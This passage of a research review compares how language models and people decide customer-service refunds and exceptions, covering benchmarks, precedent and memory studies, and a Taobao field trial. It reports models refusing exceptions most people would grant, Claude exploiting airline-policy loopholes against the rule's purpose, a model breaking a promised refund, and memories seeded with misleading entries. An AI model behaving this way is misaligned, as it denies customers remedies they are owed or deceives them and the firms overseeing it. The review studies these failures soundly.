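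The gap is an imperfect measure of judgement. If 72.7% of people grant the torn-shirt return, a model that always grants it has a gap of 27.3 points. A model that grants it at random 72.7% of the time has a gap of zero, even though it would treat customers with identical torn shirts differently. DiSorbo and colleagues partly addressed this by rerunning the fine-tuned models at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time. The flexibility of the models trained on yes/no answers didn't depend on random variation, since they tended to grant or refuse a given request consistently and refused 54.2% (GPT-4o) and 61.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) overall.

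Finally, a yes-or-no answer doesn't show why a model refuses. The prompt presents the tear as a fact, so the model doesn't lack information. It may have judged badly, or it may have assumed that a service agent has no authority to depart from the policy. In that case, the sensible action would be to pass the request to someone who has that authority, but the experiment didn't offer that option.

### Later tests with more choices

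Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the ten cases on models released in 2026. The closest test for customer service is a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) that does allow escalation. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) gave each decision-maker a business goal, a company rule and a situation in which the two conflicted. The decision-maker could comply with the rule, deviate from it or escalate to a superior. A quarter of the 1,200 cases concern customer support. In the paper's opening example, a customer has accidentally broken a new product and the warranty excludes such damage, so an exchange would be a goodwill remedy.

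Seven crowdworkers with work experience judged each case. When a case contained no added pressure, they complied 71.8% of the time, deviated 10.9% and escalated the rest. They were much less willing to break rules than the participants who bought the flour, perhaps because they could escalate, or because the cases were harder.

The models differed widely. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and the open model gpt-oss-20B, all from 2025, complied in 65% to 71% of cases, much as people did. GPT-4.1 mini escalated 79.8% of cases. Three smaller open models, Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4, were far laxer than people, deviating in 68% to 76% of cases. This is strong evidence against any general claim that language models are too strict.

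GPT-5 resembles people less than the compliance figures suggest. It escalated 31.3% of the plain cases, so it made an exception itself in at most about 4%, compared with 10.9% for people. Kawarada and colleagues then added pressures, such as a threat of bad publicity, an appeal to loyalty or an instruction from an executive. People's compliance fell to between 42% and 52%, and under pressure from superiors or colleagues they deviated in 33.4% of cases. GPT-5 escalated most cases, between 54% and 72%. For a customer with a good claim, escalation is better than refusal, provided somebody reads the escalated case.

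One pressure, a bonus or promotion for the decision-maker, raised people's deviation rate to 20.1%, while GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-20B deviated in 4% of cases or fewer. A firm that worries about staff granting exceptions for their own benefit has some reason to prefer these models.

The benchmark has no right answers, and the crowdworkers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance (0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement), so Kawarada and colleagues compared only how often people and models chose each action. Two decision-makers can each comply in 70% of cases and still disagree about which customers deserve an exception. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the cases, which were in Japanese, and human reviewers then checked them.

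Whether a model follows a rule seems to depend heavily on what else the prompt contains. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered purchases above $1,000, and suppliers with the relevant certificate cost nearly twice as much as those without it. When the prompt stated the requirement as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Adding an unlikely audit and a small fine reduced compliance to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for Gemma 4 31B. Managers' demands and pressure from employees also caused many violations. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models.

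This may explain part of the strictness in the torn-shirt study, whose prompts also include a rule and little information about the firm's goals or a manager's wishes. A firm could presumably make a model less strict by adding such information. But the cues that made the purchasing assistants less strict were irrelevant to whether breaking the rule was justified, and the rule was a legal one they should have followed. An agent that relaxes the returns policy because a manager is in a hurry would be no better at deciding remedies than one that never relaxes it.

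Other evidence suggests that models often recognise the reason for an exception and refuse anyway. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) collected cases in which a user wants help getting round a rule that is unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to justified exceptions. Models refused 75.4% of these requests. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reason the rule shouldn't apply, but this did little to make them help. The refusal rate doesn't apply to refunds, because a service agent has the power to relax the firm's own rule, while these users want to evade someone else's. The finding is still consistent with GPT-4o's fluent ethical arguments for refusing the flour.

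A more detailed instruction might help. Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, tested GPT-4o on 20 cases, having decided the sensible answer to each in advance. The model matched 16 of those answers when given a plain question. It matched 15 when told "Let's think step by step", and the extra reasoning led it to refuse a return without a receipt that it had not refused when given the plain question. Khan then wrote a prompt that made the model separate the goal from the rule, classify the rule as a hard constraint or a soft guideline, and compare the harm from keeping the rule with the harm from breaking it. The model matched 19 answers with that prompt.

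The model's one miss was refusing a request to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes. Khan had expected it to agree, but the refusal seems defensible. The idea is promising, but a test of 20 cases with one person setting the answers is weak evidence that it works. Plain GPT-4o also did surprisingly well given how rigid DiSorbo and colleagues had found it, so how strict a model looks clearly depends on who writes the cases.

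### Precedents: the recorded decision and the facts

Instead of writing better instructions, a firm can show the model precedents. These might also guide an agent through a whole conversation, but it is simplest to test them with a single written request. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, run in October 2026, mainly with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The team paraphrased nine public policies, including Best Buy's returns policy, Apple's warranty and Airbnb's refund rules. One researcher then wrote 310 requests that looked like close calls, and the team kept the 65 that DeepSeek approved in one, two or three of four attempts.

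For each request, the same researcher wrote six versions with a few details changed. Under the policy, three should be approved and three denied. DeepSeek then decided the original request after being shown three of these versions as precedents, which were marked APPROVE, marked DENY or given no decision.

One request comes from a customer who bought a video game from the online shop Steam nine days ago and has played it for three hours. They want a refund because an update removed the online co-operative mode that the shop had advertised. Steam's policy, as paraphrased, guarantees refunds within 14 days of purchase and under two hours of play, and leaves other requests to a review. Much like the warehouse customer, this customer is outside the limit and is complaining about something they didn't cause.

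Without precedents, DeepSeek approved the refund in one of six attempts. The researchers then showed it three near-copies of the request that deserved denial. One customer wanted a refund for in-game currency that the policy excludes, another had been banned for cheating, and the third had bought the game 200 days earlier and played it for 120 hours. When the near-copies were marked with the correct decision, DENY, DeepSeek approved the original request in none of six attempts. When the researchers changed only those three decisions to APPROVE, it approved the request in all six. One of its explanations cited "similar past cases".

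The same thing happened, less dramatically, across the 65 requests:

| Decision recorded on the precedents | Approval rate when their facts favour approval | Approval rate when their facts favour denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised approvals by 38.5 points in the left column and 44.9 in the right, an average of 41.7. But in the middle row, precedents whose facts favoured approval led to 26.2 points fewer approvals (before rounding) than precedents whose facts favoured denial. This may be because three hours of play looks excessive when the three customers in the precedents played for less than two.

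Without any precedents, DeepSeek approved 55.1% of these requests. With correctly decided precedents, it approved 44.1% (top left cell) or 28.7% (bottom right cell). It became stricter even when every precedent was a properly approved refund, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to teach a model when to be generous by giving it good examples.

Other models showed the same pattern. On the same requests, changing the recorded decisions moved GPT-5.6 Luna's approval rate by 32.7 points, and facts favouring approval lowered it by 21.0 points. On policies the researchers invented, the recorded decisions moved Claude Haiku 5.5's approval rate by 30.9 points. When DeepSeek reasoned before answering, the effect of the recorded decisions on the invented policies fell from 55.1 to 37.5 points. But reasoning again made a model stricter, lowering DeepSeek's approval rate without precedents from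 54.4% to 25.0%.

#### Comparison with human judgement

The effect of the facts could be a useful correction if the approved precedents help DeepSeek recognise what a valid request looks like and so spot the weak ones. To test this, three people used the written policy to judge 40 of the 65 requests, without seeing any precedents, and then agreed on an answer for each. They approved 19, denied 20 and found one impossible to decide.

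The effect was almost the same size for requests that these people denied (23.3 points) as for those they approved (24.6 points). A correction should have appeared mainly in the requests they denied. So precedents with favourable facts also led DeepSeek to refuse requests that people thought valid. Yao and colleagues can't tell whether DeepSeek gave too much weight to real differences or applied a higher standard because the other cases were strong.

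The annotators' answers show only what people think the written policy requires. People who also knew the unwritten norms of the trade might approve more.

#### Precedents from other requests

A search of past cases won't always find a near-copy of the current request, so Yao and colleagues repeated the test with precedents written for a different request under the same policy. Changing the recorded decisions in these precedents moved approvals by only 9.0 points, compared with 42.7 points in the same run when the precedents were near-copies of the request. The effect of the facts fell much less, from 29.0 to 22.3 points.

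The recorded decisions therefore have the most influence when the same problem keeps recurring, as in a week when a warehouse mislabels hundreds of parcels. If an employee refuses the first few customers because nobody has checked the log, those refusals become closely matching precedents for all the other customers' cases.

Precedents seem to affect decisions on clear-cut requests less. On 72 requests from outside the borderline group, changing the decisions on another request's precedents moved approvals by 4.0 points, which narrowly missed the researchers' test for a real effect. Precedents may help with simple rules. In 24 invented cases that needed one step of arithmetic, such as counting days against a limit, DeepSeek was right 79.9% of the time alone, 93.8% with correctly decided precedents and 81.2% with wrongly decided ones, though the difference between right and wrong precedents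 was too uncertain to rely on.

#### Re-deciding stored cases

Since a wrong decision in the records can lead to wrong decisions for new customers, Yao and colleagues tested a safeguard. Before DeepSeek saw a past case, either DeepSeek itself or Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that case again from its facts, and the new decision replaced the stored one. The researchers deliberately reversed some stored decisions to see whether the safeguard would stop them from affecting new cases.

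With a quarter of the stored decisions reversed at random, the wrong decisions shifted new ones by 15.7 points. The researchers wanted the safeguard to cut this shift by at least 70%, but four versions of it cut the shift by 31% to 50%, and each estimate was compatible with no improvement. The safeguard fell short partly because the second model made its own mistakes, which then influenced DeepSeek in the same way.

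A later, unplanned analysis looks better. It measured only the harm from the reversed decisions, which was 18.3 points when the reversals were random and 40.2 when they targeted the cases a search was most likely to find. With the safeguard, the harm was below 10 points either way. Simply hiding the stored decisions left 2.9 points of harm from random reversals and 16.7 from targeted ones, so a firm could get much of the benefit without paying for a second model.

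Neither method helps if the stored facts are incomplete. Suppose the warehouse had also mislabelled an earlier customer's parcel, the firm refused that customer, and the record holds only the dates. A second model that re-decides the case can catch a misapplied policy, but it will confirm this refusal because the record shows a return on day 45 under a 30-day policy.

### Memories that turn one refund into a rule

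Some AI systems store notes and past conversations in a memory that they search when a new question arrives. A note may record that a refund worked without recording why, so such a memory is looser than a file of precedents. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a memory mixes sound entries with misleading ones. Its 108 question-and-answer cases cover seven fields, including customer service.

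Several of the customer-service cases concern remedies that were once right and then became habits. In one, the memory contains full refunds for lost parcels, and a customer who signed for a delivery and later found one accessory missing is told they have grounds for a full refund. In another, a seven-day right to return goods for any reason is extended to shoes the customer has worn outside and scuffed. In a third, small refunds that once saved time lead to advice to pay every claim below 15 to 20 yuan without investigation.

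Memories can also make an agent too harsh. After reading forum posts about dishonest customers, an agent drafts a procedure that automatically declines refund-only requests from anyone who has returned more than 15% of their orders. This would include a customer who passed that limit because the firm had sent them several faulty items. Another agent, which remembers free gifts as having no warranty, discourages a customer whose free earbuds won't charge.

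Misleading memories affected all nine models that Xie and colleagues tested. On the first question, GPT-4o gave a misled answer in 88.9% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 67% and GPT-5 in 49%. Without any memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 27.3%, so most of its errors came from what it had retrieved. These rates combine customer service questions with medical, financial and other questions, and they don't measure how often a real firm's memory would contain such entries. They may also be too high, because the AI judge counted an answer as misled even if it only failed to warn of the risk.

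Feedback made the problem worse. After each answer, a simulated user praised shortcuts and complained about cautious replies, and the exchange was added to the memory. By the third question, GPT-5 gave misled answers in 78% of cases, compared with 59% without the feedback. Customers might well produce the same bias, since those who receive an undeserved refund are unlikely to complain.

Telling the models to be critical of what they retrieved helped somewhat, and giving them a web search and a tool for correcting wrong entries helped more. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on the first question fell from 67% to 46% with the warning and to 19% with the tools. A web search can show what a manufacturer's warranty covers but not why the firm refunded a particular customer, so the agent would need access to the original case to check memories of that kind.

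## Simulated complaint conversations

A service agent usually starts with one angry message and has to find out the rest, unlike the people and models given a written case. Researchers test this part of the job by having one language model play the customer while another handles the complaint. This lets them run thousands of conversations and compare models on the same complaints.

### How the tests work

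In a test based on the warehouse case, the simulated customer's private brief would be that the parcel came late and they want their $60 back. The agent would get the 30-day policy and tools to look up orders, pay refunds and perhaps search the warehouse log. The two models would talk until the customer was satisfied or gave up, and then a grader would assess the result.

Simulated complaint conversations depend heavily on what each party can see. In *CXBench* (2026), a test for regulated customer service, the agent sees the policy, the customer's messages and whatever its tools return, but only the simulated customer receives the private facts. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), the customer sees the agent's replies but not its tool calls or the database. An agent could therefore satisfy the customer by promising a refund it never issued, so the grader has to check the records separately.

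Some graders are programs that compare the final database with an answer key, while others are language models that read the conversation and score qualities such as courtesy. *CRM-Agent-Bench* uses programs for most of its checks and limits its AI judge to the content of the replies. Programs are more dependable, but they need an answer key, and people would often disagree about the right goodwill remedy.

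### Clear policies and a loophole

The best-known tests of this kind come from Sierra, a company that builds AI service agents. It released τ-bench in June 2024, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. An agent passes a task only if it leaves the database in exactly the state the answer key specifies and its replies contain the required information (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026, *Lost in Simulation*). τ²-bench followed in June 2025 and added telecom tasks in which the customer has to carry out some of the steps.

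*PolicyGuide* (2026) sorts τ²-bench tasks into those where the agent must refuse a request that breaks the policy and those where it must make a change correctly. Neither kind allows an exception. If the warehouse case were a τ²-bench task with the 30-day policy as written, the agent would pass by refusing the refund.

Models have improved quickly on these tasks. In April 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score on Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Retail* leaderboard, at 72%, and GPT-4o scored 63%. By 20 August 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led with 91.9%, according to AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026). On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, Claude Fable 5 led with 79.9% on 29 October 2026, according to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench Airline* (2026).

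Scores are much lower when the agent has to find the policy first. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, which announced the next version in March 2026, describes a simulated bank whose rules fill 698 documents. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks. Success rose only to about 40% when the agent received exactly the documents it needed, so reading the right rule and applying it correctly seems at least as hard as finding it. Sierra reports that GPT-5.5 has since raised the best score to 37.4%.

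Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including errors in the answer keys and contradictory policies. The March 2026 release corrected many tasks.

A subtler problem appeared when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In one airline task, a distressed customer wants to change a basic economy booking, which the policy forbids, so the answer key requires a refusal. But the policy also lets passengers change cabin and change bookings in other cabins. Claude upgraded the customer first and then changed the flight. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents this as a case of the model outpacing the benchmark.

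In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi quotes a fuller account from the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's testing. Claude found a second loophole, which was to cancel the booking and make a new one. The behaviour appeared to stem from empathy for customers in difficulty, and it lowered the model's score. It disappeared when Anthropic reworded the policy to say it was meant to prevent changes by any route.

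Whether Claude was wrong depends on why the airline has the rule. If the airline wants passengers to pay for flexibility, a customer who buys an upgrade has met that aim. If it wants no changes at all, Claude followed the rule's wording but defeated its purpose. An answer key that accepts only "refuse" would mark Claude wrong in both cases.

The goal in the prompt also seems to matter. In a simulated vending-machine business, Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to end the year with as much money as possible. According to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, it agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar and then broke its promise. That customer's claim was much clearer than the airline passenger's.

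### Complaints that emerge gradually

ServiceBench, the test that Ng and colleagues published in October 2026, has no answer key. It contains 2,500 scenarios involving airlines, hotels, restaurants, retailers, and ride-hailing and delivery firms. The team started from real public complaints on X to companies such as Delta and Walmart, built a fuller story around each one, and then selected and edited the final set by hand. Much of the detail is plausible but invented, including the company's record of each case.

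The customer's story averages about 290 words, but each message can hold at most 50. How much of the story the customer reveals depends partly on the agent's replies. The agent starts with a short summary of the complaint and the company's record. It has instructions to ask questions when needed and to offer the smallest remedy that addresses the problem. GPT-5 then scores the conversation from 1 to 5 for the outcome, the procedure and the treatment of the customer.

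#### Goodwill before the facts

Ng and colleagues split each customer's story into facts and counted how many had come up before the agent first offered a goodwill credit. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, offered a credit in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when about 19% of the story had come up.

| Model | First offer in reply 1 | In reply 2 | Later | No offer | Average share of the story heard by the first offer |
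|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 18.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.6% | 17.0% | 8.4% | 12.0% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.8% | 48.2% | 9.2% | 11.8% | 26.0% |

Ng and colleagues call this premature goodwill commitment, and they think agents use the credit as an easy way to close a complaint. Some of the early offers may have been reasonable, because the agents also had the company's record, which the percentages leave out and which could already confirm a serious failure. Waiting didn't help much, since even the agents that made their first offer in the third reply or later had heard only 20% to 37% of the story on average.

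All the models except Llama 3.3 70B offered more for severe complaints than for minor ones. Qwen3-32B's average offer rose from about $50 for minor complaints to $70 for severe ones, and GPT-5's rose from about $42 to $60. Llama 3.3 70B offered between $12 and $18 regardless of severity.

Scores did not consistently rise or fall with the amount of goodwill a model gave. Qwen3-32B gave about 40% more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but averaged about 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for DeepSeek. Llama gave the least and averaged about 2.5.

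To see how much the missing facts mattered, the researchers gave agents the customer's whole story at the start. Scores improved for outcome, procedure and treatment, and the agents became more empathetic and offered moderately more goodwill. So an early offer can easily be too small, for instance if the customer hasn't yet described the worst of what happened.

Asking the customer more questions doesn't always help. In one conversation, a hotel booking had vanished from the website without notice, and the customer wanted to know why. GPT-5 offered a $30 credit in its first reply and promised an investigation. It then asked about the room type, the number of clicks on "Pay now" and the approximate subtotal. It kept asking questions after the customer said they didn't want a long back-and-forth. The useful questions were for the firm's web team, just as the useful one in the warehouse case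 is for the warehouse.

#### Procedures, past cases and training

Ng and colleagues then gave agents two kinds of help they had developed with people from the service industry: a written procedure for handling complaints and a similar past case.

| Average score out of 5 | No help | Past case | Procedure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.45 | 3.67 | 3.92 | 3.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.50 | 3.51 | 3.90 | 3.64 |
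| Qwen3-32B | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.40 | 3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.41 | 2.59 | 2.84 | 2.49 |

The procedure raised every model's score by about 0.4 points or more. Past cases helped two models a little and barely affected the others. This is unsurprising, since DeepSeek responded erratically to precedents in the written cases. Adding a past case to the procedure removed most of its benefit. Ng and colleagues suggest that the models could not easily reconcile a specific example with general instructions.

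Part of the procedure's advantage may come from the scoring. A good complaints procedure requires staff to listen, explain the next steps and choose a proportionate remedy, and the AI judge uses much the same criteria. The procedure also did little to restrain spending. Qwen3-32B offered slightly more goodwill with it, about $75 on average compared with $71 without it.

Extra reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 benefited fairly consistently from thinking step by step or planning first. Asking models to criticise and revise their own replies lowered their scores, because the revision often made a reasonable answer worse or moved it away from what the customer wanted.

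The customer's manner also affected how agents responded. With passive customers, agents tended to wait for information instead of asking for it, while highly aggressive customers pushed them into concessions. In the conversation where Qwen3-32B exceeded its $200 cap, the customer had paid $399 for an airline lounge membership that didn't cover the trip. The agent opened with $50 and raised its offer as the customer objected, but never properly examined whether the firm had misdescribed the membership. If the firm had, the customer might have been owed a refund, and a quieter customer with the same claim might have left with $50.

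The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,125 replies from conversations that had scored at least 3 on each kind of justice. They then trained it on 1,018 pairs of better and worse replies, chosen to correct the weaknesses they had found. After training, its average score rose from 2.95 to 3.58, slightly above GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same scenarios. Customers accepted its handling in 95.8% of conversations, up from 78.6%, while its average goodwill offer fell from $86 to $45.

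Most of that gain was in how the model treated customers and explained the process. It scored 3.60 for the fairness of the outcome, still below GPT-5 at 3.84 and DeepSeek at 3.95. The training had also started from conversations the AI judge rated highly, so the model may partly have learned to score well with that judge. Even so, spending halved while more customers accepted the result, which strongly suggests that training can change the model's tendency to offer credits early.

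### Requests with several defensible answers

ServiceBench hides facts from the agent. *DRIP-R*, which Borkakoty and colleagues published in May 2026, also makes the policy unclear. Its 400 scenarios combine 40 return requests with 10 customer personalities. Under one clause in Amazon's policy, returned items should be unused and in the original packaging, with tags attached and seals intact. The clause leaves open whether a missing tag rules out the return or only reduces the refund.

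The four models were GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b (all from 2025) and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They could grant a full or partial refund, give a gift card, replace the item, refuse or escalate. All four reached the same outcome in 4.2% of scenarios and four different outcomes in 13.3%. Overall, 34% of conversations ended in a full refund, 18% in a refusal and 16% in escalation.

The researchers also ran each model three times on 98 of the scenarios and measured how often any two runs agreed.

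| Pair | Share of scenarios with the same outcome |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and itself | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and itself | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 and itself | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b and itself | 28.6% |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 41.7% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 21.1% |

The figures for repeated runs aren't directly comparable with the 4.2%, because two decisions match far more often than four do. If four people each toss a coin, any two match half the time, but all four match only one time in eight. The gap is smaller when pairs are compared with pairs. GPT-5 agreed with GPT-4.1 in 21.1% of scenarios and with itself in only 34.2%. For a customer whose request isn't covered by the policy, running the same model again could change the result almost as often as switching to another.

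These rates are weak evidence about ordinary returns, because Borkakoty and colleagues mostly chose requests that produced unstable answers. They ran 60 candidate requests three times each and kept all 35 whose outcome varied, plus five whose outcome didn't. The simulated customer's replies also varied between runs, and the agents had to ask for some facts, so two runs may have reached different outcomes because the agents had learned different facts.

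As a rough check, the team built an airline version that paired 50 tasks from τ²-bench with a policy based on Ryanair's, and ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 three times on each of 100 scenarios. GPT-4.1's outcome changed between runs in 16 scenarios and GPT-5's in 46, though GPT-5's count fell to 23 after the researchers merged outcomes with nearly the same meaning. The two models' outcomes differed from each other in 47% of the scenarios.

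The human annotators who judged ten of the retail requests also disagreed about at least one outcome in nine of them, and they marked an average of 4.1 outcomes per request as plausible. Much of the variation among models therefore comes from the policy itself. But the annotators listed possible outcomes instead of deciding the requests, so there is no human figure to compare with the 4.2%.

Adding a definite rule for each ambiguity in 80 scenarios raised the average score for following the policy by 0.26 points out of 5. Ordering the agent to reach a particular outcome worked less well, because the order sometimes contradicted the agent's own reasoning. Clearer wording also helped with Claude Opus 4.5, which stopped using the loopholes once the policy stated its purpose. Adding a rule and stating the purpose both require someone to have noticed the gap beforehand.

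#### Personality

Borkakoty and colleagues gave the agent one of five personalities, ranging from "direct" to "very helpful". With all four models, direct agents refused most often and very helpful ones least often. The outcomes that replaced refusals varied by model and included full refunds, partial refunds and escalations. The difference in refusals isn't surprising, since the very helpful agent's description says it may bend small rules. But it shows that a line about tone in the prompt can change who gets a refund, and its writer may think it affects only style.

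Customers' personalities had much smaller effects. Extraverted and neurotic customers got slightly more favourable results (correlations of 0.08 and 0.11), and agreeable customers got slightly less favourable ones (−0.05). A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. With only ten personalities in the test, one unusual character could account for much of this. The pattern is still worrying because it fits Ng and colleagues' observation that aggressive customers won concessions.

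### Too strict on paper, too generous in conversation

The quick offers of credit look like the opposite of the torn-shirt result, where models refused a return that most people would accept. The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, because both studies tested GPT-4o mini. In every written case, it and other OpenAI models refused exceptions more often than people did, yet it offered goodwill in its first reply to 62.6% of simulated customers.

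A more likely explanation is that the instructions differed. The torn-shirt prompt contained a rule and required a yes-or-no answer. ServiceBench lets the agent spend up to $200 on an apology and instructs it to help keep the customer. An agent that follows its instructions closely will tend to refuse in the first setting and pay in the second. Either response lets the agent settle the complaint without finding out what happened.

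One ServiceBench conversation contains both faults. A 71-year-old wheelchair user complained that a driver had refused to help load the chair and had made demeaning remarks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked for details, called the conduct unacceptable and issued a $50 credit. It then refused three times to refund the fare, on the grounds that the ride had been completed. Its instructions allowed a refund if the problem had seriously affected the promised service, and the lack of assistance on an accessible ride surely did. The customer left to complain to regulators.

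The agent treated the credit as discretionary and the refund as governed by a rule, which it applied too narrowly. If it handled the warehouse case the same way, it might apologise warmly, offer a $20 credit and refuse to take the item back. Many customers would accept that. The firm would keep most of the $60 and never discover that its warehouse was mislabelling parcels.

If this explanation is right, telling a model to be more generous or more strict will only replace one error with the other. Requiring it to check specific facts before it refuses or pays would be more useful. None of these experiments tests the explanation directly. A future experiment could do so by putting the torn-shirt customer into a conversation, with a goodwill budget in only some runs.

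### Simulated customers and AI judges

All of these results depend on how well a language model imitates a customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people playing the customer in the 165 original τ-bench tasks with 31 simulated customers. The agent, always GPT-5.2, passed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

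The people who played customers made the agent's job harder. About 29% of their messages were short, compared with 1% when GPT-4o played the customer, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. They also gave fewer details at a time and were more likely to accuse the agent of something. When Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5 mini to behave more like a person, some of its habits improved, but its overall resemblance to people fell.

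ServiceBench avoids part of this problem by instructing the simulated customer to withhold facts. People with at least two years' experience in service work read 200 of its conversations and rated the customers' realism 4.1 out of 5 on average. But realistic conversations can still be a poor guide to how an agent would perform with real people. The amounts of money seem especially sensitive to which model plays the customer. As the agent, GPT-5 offered an average of $53 in goodwill when GPT-5 also played the customer, but $36 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did.

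Testing with simulated customers can also miss unequal treatment. Seshadri and colleagues had people in four countries work through τ-bench retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. Among Americans, the agent succeeded for 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among Americans aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. A firm that tested its agent only on simulated customers could easily miss such a gap, and the Chicago shops are a reason to look for one.

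Participants in both studies were playing a role and had none of their own money at stake, so field experiments are a better guide to how real customers react.

AI judges raise other doubts. In ServiceBench, each of the four AI judges favoured models from its own family. GPT-5 did so only slightly, and its scores matched those of human raters about as well as the raters matched one another, with correlations of roughly 0.8. In DRIP-R, human raters gave the same score in only 23% of comparisons, and their agreement was no better than chance on most measures, so there was no firm human standard to check the AI judge against.

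Some findings don't depend on such scores. They rest on whether a reply gave a refund or offered credit, which takes far less judgement to decide than how fair the reply was. The findings that models make goodwill offers early and that they disagree with each other are therefore more reliable than the rankings of which model handles complaints best.

Programs that check the database can also miss whether customers got what they needed. Zhou and colleagues found that people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check to be successful, and judged a third of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these people may have been pleased with a refund that broke the policy, or annoyed by a correct refusal. Others may have got what they needed in a way the answer key didn't include.

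### The missing human comparison

*DRIP-R*, like ServiceBench, does not compare models with human service agents. An employee with a queue of angry customers and permission to spend $200 might also offer $50 in the first reply. The 92% figure for Qwen3-32B therefore shows that the model decides early, but not that a person would do better.

One registered trial, *Boundaries of Generative AI Capabilities in Multi-tasking Environments* (Wu, 2026), compares human agents with an AI agent in an experiment with a large customer service company. Students play customers using scenario cards, without knowing which type of agent they are talking to. The plan assigns 574 inquiries to human agents and 654 to the AI agent. The registration, last updated on 6 July 2026, lists the trial as ongoing, with an end date of 31 October, and gives no results. The inquiries range from product questions to personal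 recommendations, so the trial may reveal little about remedies even once results are available.

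## Field experiments in working customer service

Several firms have tested AI systems on customers with real orders and complaints, mostly on shopping platforms and with models from 2024 or earlier. The researchers had no list of correct remedies to check the results against, so they judged them mainly by customer ratings, repeat contacts and profit.

### What ratings, repeat contacts and profit measure

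Suppose two customers each ask for a $60 refund on day 45. The firm's warehouse delayed the first customer's parcel, and the second customer forgot the deadline. The table shows what the firm would probably see after each decision.

| Decision | Correct? | Rating | Repeat contact | Immediate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the wronged customer | Yes | High | Unlikely | $60 |
| Refuse the wronged customer | No | Low, or middling after a kind reply | Only if the customer suspects a mistake | None |
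| Refund the forgetful customer | No | High | Unlikely | $60 |
| Refuse the forgetful customer | Yes | Low, or middling after a kind reply | Possible, if the customer tries again | None |

Each measure depends mostly on whether the customer got the money, and hardly at all on whether the firm owed it. A system that refunded every customer would get good ratings and few repeat contacts. Profit over a longer period captures some of the harm from wrongful refusals, because customers who realise a firm has treated them unfairly may stop buying.

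The measures work better for mistakes that customers can see. Someone who receives too small a refund, or never receives the refund an agent promised, will probably complain again.

### An AI agent with a human supervisor

Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, had about 38,000 customer service workers in 2024. In May of that year, Alibaba introduced an AI service agent that read the customer's order and past chats, asked follow-up questions and applied Taobao's standard procedures. These procedures are decision trees that set out the reply and the action for common problems. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this agent from 15 to 31 August 2024.

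Of the 647 workers in the trial, 302 supervised the AI agent on the chats it could handle and dealt with all other chats themselves, while 345 worked without it. The data cover 680,676 chats, including those from the two weeks before the trial. Only 5.8% were "AI-eligible", meaning the problem was standard enough for the AI agent.

In AI-eligible chats, the AI agent shortened the conversation by 16.8% and lowered the average rating by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Repeat contacts about the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, but the rise wasn't statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the AI agent solved as many problems as people did, because the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about five percentage points. When Wang and colleagues analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 percentage points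 and was statistically significant.

Few of these chats involved remedies. Of the chats the AI agent finished alone, 73% were about payment, 11% about promotions and only 3% about after-sales problems, even though after-sales problems made up almost half of all chats. The warehouse customer would probably have gone straight to a person.

#### Four ways a chat could go

One program checked for requests beyond the AI agent's abilities and another for signs of frustration. Either could pass the chat to the supervising worker, who could also take over without an alert. Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 chats by what happened and matched each with a similar chat that a worker had handled from the start without the AI agent.

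| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +19.1% | +0.4 points* | −0.007* |
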